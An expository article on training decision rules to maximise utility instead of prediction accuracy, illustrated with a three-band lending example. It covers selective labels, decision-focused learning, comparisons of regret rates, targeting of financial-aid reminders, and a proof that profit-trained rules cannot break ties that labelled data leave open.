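# Learning to maximise the utility of decisions rather than the accuracy of predictions

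## Predictors, decision rules and utility

Automated decision systems usually work in two steps. A statistical model first estimates how likely some outcome is, and a fixed rule then turns the estimate into an action. For example, a bank might lend only if the estimated chance of repayment passes a cut-off. Criminal justice has used statistical risk assessment since the parole decisions of the 1920s, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) recount in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. One tool in American courts, COMPAS, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors. Banks score loan applicants in much the same way, and insurers score claims.

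This design encourages engineers to concentrate on making the model as accurate as they can and to assume that good decisions will follow. The alternative is to train the decision rule itself to maximise the profit or other benefit it will bring in use. Kilbertus, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues argued for this alternative in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2020), for settings where the decision-maker never learns what would have happened without a refusal. A lending example can illustrate most of the terms needed to compare the two approaches.

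### What the lender predicts

The lender holds a record x of each applicant's salary, education and credit history. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays the loan and 0 if they default. A predictor is a function that takes x and returns an estimated probability of repayment, such as 0.74.

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction once the outcome is known. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The prediction of 0.74 has a log loss of 0.30 if the applicant repays and 1.35 if the applicant defaults. Squared error, another common loss function, gives 0.07 and 0.55 in the same two cases. Training a predictor means adjusting its parameters to minimise the training loss, which is the average loss over a set of past cases.

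The lender cares about future applicants, though, so the relevant measure is prediction risk, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines as the expected loss over a population. Training loss is a reasonable estimate of prediction risk when the past cases are a random sample of that population, but may not be otherwise.

Suppose applicants with a certain record repay with true probability p, and the predictor returns q for them. The expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest at q = p, and the expected log loss is also smallest there. With enough representative data and a flexible enough model, minimising prediction risk therefore leads to the true probabilities. Neither loss depends on what a loan earns or what a default costs.

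### What the lender does

A policy, or decision rule, gives for each record x the probability π(x) of accepting the applicant. A threshold rule is the special case in which π(x) is 1 if the predicted probability reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The definition also allows stochastic policies, which accept some applicants with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. These policies are useful because of what a lender can learn by using them. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, notes that in practice an algorithm more often supports or informs a human than decides alone, and argues that the core issues are the same either way.

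The utility of a policy is its expected profit per applicant. It depends on a cost c, between 0 and 1, which is what accepting an applicant costs on a scale where a good outcome is worth 1. The payoffs are then:

- 1 − c for a loan that the applicant repays
- −c for a loan on which the applicant defaults
- 0 for a refusal

If p(x) is the true probability of repayment, accepting an applicant with record x earns p(x)(1 − c) − (1 − p(x))c on average, which simplifies to p(x) − c. Weighting by the probability of acceptance and averaging over applicants gives

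u(π) = E[ π(x) · (p(x) − c) ]

Utility is an average over all applicants, including those the lender rejects. A policy that makes a large profit on each loan but grants very few loans can therefore have low utility.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues introduced this formula for pretrial detention and called it the *immediate* utility because it leaves out long-term and systemic effects. It also treats every good outcome as equally valuable and uses the same c for every case. Real loans would break both assumptions because they differ in size. If the cost depends only on the record, c can be replaced with c(x) and the formula still works. A harder problem is that the formula assumes the population does not change. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study the case where it does, for example because applicants change their records to get approved.

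### Why a threshold is optimal when the probabilities are known

Suppose the lender knows p(x) exactly. The best policy then follows in three lines.

1. Applicants with record x contribute in proportion to π(x)(p(x) − c), and the lender controls only π(x), which must lie between 0 and 1.
2. If p(x) is above c, the contribution is largest at π(x) = 1; if p(x) is below c, it is largest at π(x) = 0; if the two are equal, every choice earns nothing.
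3. The choice for one record does not restrict the choice for another, so making the best choice for each record gives the best average: accept exactly when p(x) ≥ c.

The textbook derives the same rule starting from prediction. In general, the decision with the smallest expected loss is to accept when the ratio of the probability of a good outcome to the probability of a bad one reaches a threshold set by the four possible losses. With the lender's payoffs as negative losses, the threshold is c/(1 − c), and p/(1 − p) ≥ c/(1 − c) is equivalent to p ≥ c. Prediction and decision therefore do not conflict in principle, because the lender needs only the true probability and the cost.

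The proof that a single threshold is optimal assumes that the decision rule uses the true conditional probability. The survey *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) names as a key condition for optimality that the score closely approximate this probability. A lender has only an estimate, and the proof does not carry over to a rule that uses one.

The third line of the argument can also fail when a requirement makes the decision on one applicant depend on the decisions on others. Demographic parity, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call statistical parity, requires a policy to accept the same share of applicants in every group, such as men and women. Under that constraint, accepting one more woman may require the lender to accept one more man. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, the best policy still applies thresholds to the true probability,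 but the threshold differs from group to group.

### A lender with three bands of applicants

In a hypothetical example of the formula, a lender has a cost of c = 0.7, the value that Kilbertus and colleagues gave to an imaginary new bank that expects to be profitable if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. A repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default loses 0.7, so one default cancels the profit on more than two repaid loans. Applicants fall into three bands, and the lender knows each applicant's band.

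| Band | Share of applicants | Share who repay | Average profit per loan (p − c) | Contribution to utility if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 30% | 74% | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| C | 20% | 40% | −0.30 | −0.060 |

Each figure in the last column is the band's share multiplied by its average profit per loan. Accepting band A alone earns 0.125 per applicant. Accepting A and B earns 0.137, the maximum, because both bands repay more than 70% of the time and band C does not. On 1,000 applicants the difference is 12 units, or about 9% of the maximum profit, where a unit is the gross value of one repaid loan.

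Lending to everyone earns 0.077, a little over half the optimum. The 70% cut-off applies to each kind of applicant separately, and the profits on band A cover the losses on band C. A lender who accepted everybody might wrongly conclude that the policy was sound, because 77.7% of all applicants would repay.

A lender with no experience of Band B applicants could easily mistake the band for a loss-maker, because its true repayment rate is only four points above the cost.

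### Selective labels

A real lender does not know the three repayment rates at the start. It must estimate them from past loans, and it finds out whether an applicant repays only by lending to them. Data that record outcomes only for accepted cases have selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) for domains where the observed outcomes are a consequence of the decision-makers' earlier choices.

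In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its human loan officers. If the model would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the company could check its records to see whether the borrower defaulted. But it had no repayment records for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved. Those records would have shown whether the company could lend to more people without losing money.

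Bail was the leading example for Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the defendant is free in the meantime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the judge may set bail at an amount the defendant cannot raise, and the defendant may then stay in detention. Whether the label exists can therefore depend on the defendant's money as well as the judge's ruling.

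In insurance fraud, "accepting" a claim here means choosing it for investigation, and the good outcome for the investigator is finding fraud. Insurers can establish fraud with high certainty only by investigating, and they typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025). The share of claims with labels can therefore be tiny. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) reports that 99.9% of claims at Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, go through without investigation. The paper's research dataset holds about 2.5 million claims that were never investigated for fraud or money laundering, and 3,530 claims in the three classes that came out of investigations.

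The insurer also differs from a bank in recording uninvestigated claims as legitimate, whereas a bank leaves the outcome of a refused loan blank. Any fraud the insurer missed therefore enters the training data as an honest claim. Medical diagnosis is like lending in that outcomes can be missing. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of patients whose final diagnosis is recorded only if they had the test.

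Selective labels also explain why Kilbertus and colleagues give a refusal a payoff of zero. A lender might want to count the harm of refusing somebody who would have repaid, but it cannot compute that harm from its records, because nobody observes what a refused applicant would have done. A constant payoff g for every refusal would make no real difference, because it affects the choice of policy in the same way as raising the cost from c to c + g. The utility therefore leaves out a real harm, which D'Amour notes falls most directly on the applicant, whereas a default most directly hurts the lender.

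The other choice is which action counts as positive. Corbett-Davies and colleagues attached the payoff to detention, where the benefit is a violent crime prevented and c is the cost of detaining someone. But a court sees the outcome only for defendants it releases. Kilbertus and colleagues attach the payoff to the action that reveals the outcome. For a court, the two versions rank policies identically. Compared with detaining a defendant, releasing them gains c if no crime follows and loses 1 − c if one does. These are the lender's payoffs with 1 − c in place of c. The second version is more convenient for learning because every nonzero payoff then comes with a label.

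### Learning to predict and learning to decide

Kilbertus and colleagues call the usual approach "learning to predict". Its only goal is to predict accurately on the training data, typically under the implicit assumption that those data are a random sample of the cases the system will face. The lender fits a predictor to its repayment records and accepts every applicant who scores at least 0.7.

They use "learning to decide" to mean learning to maximise the utility of a policy under the conditions of deployment. In the three-band example, the lender looks for the combination of acceptance probabilities for A, B and C that earns the most across all applicants, including any its past loans did not cover.

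The definition replaces the loss with the utility, and the cases on record with the whole population that the policy will face. Either change can be made without the other. A lender could maximise profit on its past borrowers alone, which changes the objective but not the sample, or it could correct the sample and still minimise log loss. If learning to decide does better in an experiment, the gain could therefore come from either change or both. If the lender knows the true probabilities, neither change matters, and learning to predict and learning to decide both accept A and B. The two approaches can differ when the lender has to learn from its own records, because a lender that uses a fixed threshold never gets labels for the applicants it rejects.

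In a footnote, Kilbertus and colleagues restrict "learning to predict" to simple point estimates obtained by minimising risk on the available data, which considerably narrows the contrast with learning to decide. A point estimate gives a single best answer for each case, without indicating how much evidence supports it. They allow that more careful predictions, which model how the labels went missing or include proper estimates of uncertainty, "may not be prone to the same issues". They also say their notion of learning to decide is not immediately related to Bayesian decision theory, the older tradition in which a decision-maker compares actions by their expected utility under explicit uncertainty.

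They adopted the restriction because most work on fairness in machine learning used the simple version. This is a reasonable description of their target, but it limits the claim. A lender who attaches a wide margin of error to band B, and lends to a few such applicants to narrow it, is still using a predictor, and results against "learning to predict" in the paper's sense do not apply to that lender.

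## When an accurate predictor is enough, and when it is not

If a lender had a repayment record for every past applicant, including the ones it refused, learning to predict and learning to decide would use the same data and differ only in their training objective. That difference matters because real lenders have limited data and simplified models, so their predictors make errors, and some errors cost more than others.

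### How a less accurate predictor can earn more

The lender in the three-band example has a cost of 0.7 and must choose between two predictors.

| | Band A | Band B | Band C | Mean squared error | Bands accepted | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0 | A and B | 0.137 |
| Predictor 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.0011 | A | 0.125 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.0143 | A and B | 0.137 |

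The error column gives the mean squared difference between predicted and true rates, weighted by the size of each band. Predictor 1 is exactly right about 70% of applicants and six points too low about the rest. Predictor 2 is wrong about everybody and has 13 times the error, yet it earns the maximum profit. A threshold rule depends only on whether each prediction reaches 0.7. Predictor 2 puts every band on the correct side of that threshold, whereas Predictor 1 misplaces band B.

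The lender would choose Predictor 1 if it used the usual measures. It cannot see the true rates, so it would score each predictor against actual repayments and defaults. Even a perfect predictor has a squared error of 0.129 on this test, while Predictor 1 scores 0.131 and Predictor 2 scores 0.144. Log loss gives the same ranking, with 0.41 for Predictor 1 and 0.46 for Predictor 2.

The accuracy of the predictions limits how much the lender can lose. A prediction q causes a wrong decision only if q and the true probability p fall on opposite sides of c, so p is closer to c than it is to q. The profit lost on that applicant, |p − c|, is therefore at most |p − q|. Averaged over all applicants, the lost utility cannot exceed the average absolute error of the predictions. Predictor 1 has an average absolute error of 0.018 and loses 0.012. Predictor 2 has an average absolute error of 0.113 and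 loses nothing. A very accurate predictor is therefore always good enough, and an inaccurate one sometimes is. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that, because only errors that put q on the wrong side of c affect decisions, several predictors can share the maximum utility, and a predictor that falls short of it can be closer to the true probabilities than one that reaches it.

The two criteria conflict only because neither predictor is correct. If the lender added a correct third predictor, which gave 0.95, 0.74 and 0.40, both criteria would rank it best, although Predictor 2 would still tie with it on utility. Statisticians call a model class misspecified when it does not contain the true relation between features and outcome. The two original predictors form a misspecified class. A more common example is the class of straight lines when the true relation is curved.

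### Training a predictor on its decisions

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the cost of the decisions it leads to. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, defines the decision loss of a prediction as the true cost of the decision that follows from it, minus the true cost of the best decision. For the lender, the best decision in hindsight is to accept everyone who repays and refuse everyone who defaults, so the decision loss is:

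- 0 for accepting an applicant who repays or refusing one who defaults
- 0.7 for accepting an applicant who defaults
- 0.3 for refusing an applicant who would have repaid

The average decision loss is 0.108 for Predictor 1 and 0.096 for Predictor 2. This 0.012 difference equals the difference in utility, because the profit of the best decision in hindsight is the same whichever predictor the lender uses. Minimising average decision loss therefore maximises utility.

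In Liu's example, a traveller chooses between two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather, which runs from 0 to 8. The traveller should switch routes where the expected cost of the uncertain route crosses 1, at about x = 1. A least-squares line through the data has a much higher R², the usual measure of fit, than a second line that Liu draws. But the least-squares line crosses 1 at x = 4, so a traveller who relied on it would take the wrong route whenever x was between 1 and 4. The second line fits worse but crosses 1 in the right place. Liu also imagines adding 5 to the cost of every trip with x below 1. This would greatly change the data by any standard statistical distance, but it would not change what the traveller should do.

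### Why the decision loss is hard to minimise

Engineers usually train a model by gradient descent. They calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails for the decision loss. If the lender raises the prediction for band B from 0.68 to 0.69, the decision and the loss stay the same, so the gradient is zero. At 0.70 the decision flips and the loss jumps, so the gradient does not exist there. The gradient is zero at both 0.50 and 0.69, even though 0.69 is closer to a better decision.

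The same happens in larger problems, such as choosing a path through a road network. Each path is the best choice for a whole region of predicted costs, so the loss is flat inside each region and can jump at the borders. Averaging the loss over the possible outcomes for one record does not help, because, as Liu shows, the expected decision loss also has a zero gradient almost everywhere.

The common remedy is a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to optimise and replaces the decision loss during training. Elmachtoub and Grigas developed an influential one called SPO+, which is convex, so any minimum that gradient descent finds is a global minimum. Other methods add random noise to the predictions or interpolate between the flat regions. All of these require solving the decision problem again for every gradient, which can be very slow for large routing or scheduling problems.

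Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid the repeated solving. When costs are linear, doubling all the predicted costs leaves the decision unchanged, so only their direction matters, and doubling all the true costs doubles the decision loss, so cases with larger true costs should count for more. Their surrogate loss is the squared error between the prediction and the direction of the true cost, weighted by the size of that cost. In their experiments it matched the decision quality of the leading methods and cut training time by orders of magnitude.

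To apply the method, the lender gives each past borrower a target of +1 with weight 0.3 if they repaid, or −1 with weight 0.7 if they defaulted. It then fits the targets by weighted least squares and accepts anyone with a positive score. A flexible model would give scores of about +0.78 for band A, +0.10 for band B and −0.56 for band C, which lead to the right decision for all three. If loans varied in size, the weights would grow with the money at stake. The speed gain does not matter here, because each decision takes only a single comparison. The scores can also no longer be read as probabilities.

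Decision-focused methods have also been used at national scale. Sierra Leone's government distributes free medicines to health facilities once a quarter, and some facilities ran out while others had a surplus. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts demand at each facility and then allocates the national stock to minimise expected shortages. Its training gives extra weight to facilities that are likely to be under-stocked, because forecasting errors do the most harm there. In 2023 the government used the system in 5 randomly selected districts out of 16. It increased consumption of the allocated medicines by an estimated 19%, based on a comparison of 312 facilities in those districts with 746 elsewhere. The researchers measured consumption because nobody records the patients whom a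 facility turns away. The government then adopted the system nationwide.

The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the decision-aware loss. The system, which replaced an Excel tool, also pooled data across facilities and used census and satellite data to correct for poor records. An accurate conventional forecast might have delivered a good part of the 19% gain. The full method did outperform existing approaches on historical data before deployment.

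### When plain prediction learns faster

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) showed in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that training on the decision loss or a surrogate for it can be a mistake, even for a lender that cares only about its decisions. They compared methods by regret, the expected profit lost relative to the best possible policy, and asked how fast it shrinks as the number of records n grows.

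Their simplest example has one unknown parameter, θ. The decision-maker chooses a number between −1 and 1 and pays that number times an uncertain cost. The expected cost equals a feature x, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and observed costs include random noise with variance 1. The best decision is 1 when x is negative and −1 when it is positive. The decision-maker knows that the expected cost has the form x − θ but does not know that θ is 0. Using a wrong θ raises the average payment by θ²/2.

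1. Plain prediction estimates θ as the average feature minus the average observed cost. The variance of this estimate is 1/n, so the expected regret is 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 observations.
2. The decision-focused method chooses the θ whose decisions would have cost least on the past data. Over 500 simulated datasets at each sample size from 32 to 2,048, its regret fell roughly as n to the power −2/3.

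Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as much data with plain prediction and about 32 times as much with the decision-focused method. Plain prediction needs less data because it uses the size of every observed cost, including costs far from the switching point, while the decision-focused method uses only what the data imply about decisions. Two values of θ that lie between the same two neighbouring observations of x produce the same past decisions, so the decision-focused method cannot distinguish them.

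The general theorems depend on how often the best two decisions are nearly tied. Suppose the probability that the best decision beats the next best by less than δ shrinks like δ^α. When the model class contains the truth, regret under plain prediction then falls at least as fast as n^(−(1+α)/2), up to logarithmic factors, and the corresponding rate for the decision-focused method is n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). The simple example has α = 1. If α = 0, near-ties can be common and both rates slow to n^(−1/2). The theorems cover accept-or-refuse decisions as a special case, so they apply directly to the lender.

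All of this requires a correct model class. Hu and colleagues tested what happens without one by simulating journeys across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 road segments. The true costs were fifth-degree polynomials in five features, and the training sets had 50 to 1,000 records. The decision-focused method used SPO+.

- With a model that contained the right polynomial terms, plain regression had lower regret.
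- With a straight-line model, SPO+ had lower regret, although its regret could still be high in absolute terms.
- With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth relation, plain regression won again and did nearly as well as it had with the correct polynomial terms.

The kernel result is probably the most useful for practitioners. A lender who finds that decision-focused training improves a simple model might gain more by replacing that model. Hu and colleagues also note that SPO+ is guaranteed to find the best decisions only if the model class is correct, which is when they expect plain prediction to do better. The strongest reason they find for decision-focused training is that someone has deliberately chosen a simple model, such as a shallow decision tree that a loan officer can read.

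Later work extended the comparison to nonlinear costs and continuous decisions, such as how much stock to order or how to divide a portfolio. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) added a third method, which uses no model and picks the decision that did best on past data. With a correct model and plenty of data, plain prediction performed best, followed by decision-focused training and then the model-free method. This ranking held across the whole distribution of regret, so plain prediction was also less likely to produce very large losses. With a misspecified model, the ranking reversed completely.

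Every model has flaws, so this result is an odd guide for practice if taken literally, because the slightest flaw would reverse the ranking. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore measured how much a flaw matters. Their measure is the extra expected cost, with unlimited data, of choosing the model that best fits the data instead of the one that gives the best decisions. For the lender's two predictors, this extra cost is 0.012. The paper found that decision-focused training has lower regret when the extra cost is large enough, and that plain prediction is less prone to extreme losses when the model is nearly correct.

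*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of the model's error with the sampling noise in the data, which shrinks as 1/√n. If the model error is much smaller than the noise, plain prediction has the lowest regret. If it is much larger, the model-free method has the lowest regret and plain prediction the highest. When the two are about equal, no method is best in general. The model-free method has the least bias and plain prediction has the least variance, and the best method depends on the direction of the model's error, because some errors hardly affect the decision.

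The right choice can therefore change as the data grow. If a lender keeps the same slightly wrong model, the model error stays the same while the noise shrinks, so plain prediction should do better at first and decision-focused training later. This gives the lender a reason to repeat the comparison from time to time, but not a way to forecast when the switch will come, because the theorems of Lan and colleagues do not strictly cover accept-or-refuse decisions.

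### Whether prediction and decision can stay separate

The output of plain prediction also remains useful when the decision problem changes. Suppose the lender's cost rises from 0.7 to 0.85, so that only band A is profitable. Predictor 1 still gives band A 0.95, so the lender accepts it and earns 0.05 per applicant. Predictor 2 gives 0.80 to everyone in bands A and B, so the lender refuses every applicant and earns nothing. A lender who had chosen Predictor 2 for its utility would have to retrain it.

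Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, extended the same idea to a planner who must admit a limited share of people to a programme, such as a job or a loan scheme, and who may value good outcomes more highly in a disadvantaged group. Their "equity irrelevance result" is that the planner's preferences between groups should not affect how the predictor learns from data. The planner should give the predictor every available characteristic, including group membership, and apply the preferences only when deciding whom to admit, because constraining the predictor would only lose information. Kilbertus and colleagues trace the case for separating prediction from decision to this paper and to earlier work by Kleinberg and others.

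The argument is convincing under its assumptions, three of which matter here. First, the model gives every combination of group and characteristics its own average outcome, so a restricted model class never forces the planner to choose which errors to accept. A lender with a misspecified model does face that choice, and Predictor 1 and Predictor 2 show that the right choice can depend on the cost. Second, the planner must have data that do not depend on earlier decisions, and Kilbertus and colleagues object that selective labels break this condition. Third, everyone must agree on the outcome to predict, as Rambachan and colleagues point out. They cite a health-care tool that produced large racial disparities because its designers had trained it to predict the cost of caring for a patient instead of the patient's health, a problem that no choice of threshold could fully repair.

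Other researchers want to build the social objective into training. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) proposes that learning frameworks include a notion of social welfare that accounts for how scarce resources are and how people respond. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, train one predictor jointly for accuracy, similar errors across groups, and fair final allocations. They motivate this with a hypothetical predictor that underestimates how much a disadvantaged group would benefit from a resource. A policy that equalises the predicted benefits then gives that group more than its true benefits justify.

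The disagreement depends partly on what the decision-maker knows. In Wang and Chen's example, the decision-maker treats the biased predictions as accurate. A planner who knew the size of the bias could correct for it when making the decision, without retraining the predictor. Wang and Chen's proposal is more attractive when nobody knows how large the bias is but the training data include the true benefits.

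Separation also requires predicting the right quantity. The lender's profit is linear in the outcome, so the lender needs only the probability of repayment. Liu's tutorial treats a shop's decision about how much to stock as the newsvendor problem. If an item costs the shop 3 and each lost sale costs it 10, the best order covers demand 70% of the time. The shop should therefore forecast the 70th percentile of demand, because even a perfect forecast of average demand would generally lead to the wrong order. Groups of customers with very different demand can call for the same order if they share that percentile. For some problems with several products, a single forecast for each product is not enough, and the shop needs the whole distribution of demand.

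### When the decision changes the outcome

A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so a lender can estimate what accepting an applicant would achieve by predicting repayment. In many other decisions, people could have a good outcome whether or not the decision-maker acts. A college that reminds students to renew their financial aid wants to know how much the reminder raises each student's chance of renewing. If a student would renew anyway, the reminder achieves nothing, however accurately the college predicts the renewal.

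The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect for people with features x:

τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | x ]

Y(1) is a student's outcome with the reminder, and Y(0) is the same student's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, even with complete records, so effects are harder to estimate than ordinary outcomes. A randomised experiment solves part of the problem because random assignment puts similar students in both groups.

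*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested the difference on two such experiments, which the City University of New York and the design firm ideas42 ran among community-college students who had not yet renewed their federal aid application. A control group received the college's usual emails. The others also received texts and emails that encouraged them to make a plan and warned them what they could lose. The 2017 experiment had 25,167 students, half of whom got the extra messages. These raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%, an effect of 6.4 percentage points. The 2018 experiment had 40,638 students, 86% of whom got the extra messages, and the effect was 12.1 points.

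Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half of the students. They built some rules for choosing whom to remind from a causal forest, which combines thousands of decision trees that split students into groups with different responses to the reminder. They built others from an ordinary prediction of who would file without a reminder. They scored each rule on students whose data had not been used to build it, so that the scores would not be inflated.

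| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simple model based on predicted filing | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked worse than reminding students chosen at random. Many organisations would target by apparent need, since this sounds sensible and needs no experiment. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza that found a similar problem in marketing, where companies trying to keep customers often target those most likely to leave.

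The simple model explains the failure. It assumes that a reminder shifts the log-odds of filing, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount for everyone. A shift of 0.27, for example, raises a student's chance of filing from 37% to about 43%. The same shift adds nearly 7 points for a student at 50%, but only about 1.5 points at 5% and 2 points at 90%, so light encouragement works best on people who are undecided.

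Prediction was still valuable in this study. The best rule combined an accurate prediction of who would file with a one-parameter model of the reminder's effect. It beat the causal forest, whose estimates were noisy. Targeting the students most likely to file also worked well, and for large groups it beat the forest too. In simulations, the forest did best only when effects varied much more between students than they seemed to in the real data, and halving the sample made it worse when the variation was weak. As in the comparison of decision-focused and plain training, a restrictive model that is roughly right can beat a flexible one when the data are noisy.

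The university needed the experiment to know which rule to use. Low-probability students responded least, but this may not hold for a stronger intervention, such as personal help with the form. To choose whom to remind, Athey and colleagues tuned the causal forest for the value of the resulting policy, and the settings they selected differed from those that gave the lowest error in estimating effects.

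### Tests before choosing a training method

With complete labels, a practitioner can check most of these conditions directly:

- Write down the profit of each decision under each outcome. If profit is not linear in the outcome, an average or a probability may not be enough, and the model should forecast a percentile or the full distribution.
- Ask whether the outcome could happen under either decision. If the decision might change it, randomise the decision for a sample of cases and estimate the effect.
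- Look at held-out cases with predictions just below and just above the cost, and compare their actual outcomes with the cost. This can take a lot of data. For a group like band B, which repays 74% of the time against a cost of 70%, the lender needs about 480 outcomes before the gap reaches two standard errors.
- Try a more flexible predictor before changing the objective, and compare the utility of the decisions instead of the log loss.
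- Train the same model on a surrogate for the decision loss and compare utility on held-out cases. Repeat the comparison when the dataset has grown substantially.
- Recalculate utility at other plausible costs. If the cost changes often, a predictor with accurate probabilities will save repeated retraining.

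## What labels collected under a fixed threshold cannot teach

Most checks on a training method need outcomes from applicants on both sides of the cut-off. A lender that has always used the same threshold has repayment records from only one side. Making more loans does not supply the missing records, because the new loans go to the same kinds of applicant as before.

### The distribution that a policy induces

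Let P(x) be the share of applicants with record x, p(x) the probability that they repay, and π₀(x) the probability that the lender's current policy accepts them. A repaid loan to such a person enters the data only if the person applies, the lender accepts and the borrower repays, which happens with probability P(x) · π₀(x) · p(x). Dividing by the overall acceptance rate, E[π₀(x)], gives the share of the labelled data that consists of such loans. The same reasoning covers defaults, so for either outcome y

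P₀(x, y) = P(y | x) · π₀(x) · P(x) / E[π₀(x)]

Kilbertus and colleagues call P₀ the distribution that π₀ induces. The policy changes the mix of records in the data but not P(y | x), the chance of each outcome for a given record. In the three-band example, the lender's choice of whom to accept has these effects:

| Bands accepted | Borrowers from A | Borrowers from B | Borrowers from C | Borrowers who repay |
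|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 30% | 20% | 77.7% |
| A and B | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 87.1% |
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The last column does not represent the whole population well, but the records for each accepted band are reliable. Band B's borrowers repay 74% of the time whether they make up 30% of the data or 37.5%.

If a policy accepts everybody with the same probability, for example by flipping a coin, π₀ cancels out of the formula and the induced distribution equals the original one. Any other policy distorts the distribution. Kilbertus and colleagues write that the usual assumption of a random sample fails when π₀ is not optimal. It also fails for the optimal policy, which never lends to band C, but a lender that already has the optimal policy loses nothing as a result.

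Under a threshold rule, π₀(x) is either 0 or 1, so the induced distribution is the original one with everything below the threshold removed and the rest scaled up. The repayment rates of refused applicants are multiplied by zero, so two populations that differ only below the threshold produce the same distribution of data. If the lender accepts only band A, its records would look the same whether band B's repayment rate was 74% or 60%, although accepting band B would make money at 74% and lose money at 60%. After 10,000 loans, the lender would know band A's repayment rate to within about half a percentage point, but band B's could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

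Economists say that such data only partially identify a quantity, meaning that they confine it to a range that does not shrink as the sample grows. Band A earns the lender 0.125 per applicant. Band B contains 30% of applicants, so adding it would change the utility by between 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21 and 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = +0.09. The utility of accepting both bands could therefore be anywhere from −0.085 to 0.215. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives partial identification results for evaluating algorithms on such data. Its results give a single answer only under two assumptions. The first is that labels are missing at random, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label exists is unrelated to the outcome. The second is strict overlap, which means that no kind of case has a vanishingly small chance of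 getting a label. A threshold on recorded features satisfies the first assumption but violates the second.

Human decisions can violate both. The paper's example is a judge who sees more than the algorithm's covariates. A loan officer might interview everyone in band B and lend only to the most convincing half, who repay 85% of the time. The lender would wrongly assume that the whole band repays at that rate. The formula for P₀ does not cover this case, because acceptance depends on something outside x. Kilbertus states that the analysis assumes no such hidden information.

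### Proposition 1: a tie that the data cannot break

One response is to train the lender's rule on profit instead of log loss. Kilbertus and colleagues consider a lender who does this with its existing labelled data, choosing the predictor whose threshold rule would have earned the most on past borrowers. Their full objective also subtracts a penalty when a policy treats two groups unequally. When the penalty's weight is zero, the objective is utility with P₀ in place of P.

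Proposition 1 says the following. Let V be a set of records with positive probability under P, and suppose that

P(y = 1 | V) ≥ c and P₀(y = 1 | V) < c

Then some predictor Q₀ maximises the training objective, but its threshold rule earns less on the whole population than the threshold rule of the best predictor, Q*. So if some group is worth accepting but does not look so in the labelled data, training for profit can produce a less profitable rule than the best one available.

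The proof runs as follows:

1. The set of records that a deterministic rule accepts, W₁, describes the rule completely. It refuses all the others, W₀.
2. Q* accepts everybody in V, because V repays at a rate of at least c.
3. The old policy π₀ accepted nobody in V. Kilbertus and colleagues infer this from the low repayment rate of V under P₀.
4. Profit on past borrowers depends only on what the new rule does with records that π₀ accepted. Changing the decision on any other record leaves the training objective as it was.
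5. So take any maximiser and make it refuse everyone whom π₀ refused. It is still a maximiser, and it refuses V.
6. It now differs from Q* on a set of positive probability, and it earns less.

The fourth step carries the argument. A lender that has lent only to band A could adopt any of four rules that keep band A:

| Bands the new rule accepts | Profit per past borrower | Utility over all applicants |
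|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.137 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| A, B and C | 0.25 | 0.077 |

The training objective ranks them equally, and the worst earns less than half as much as the best.

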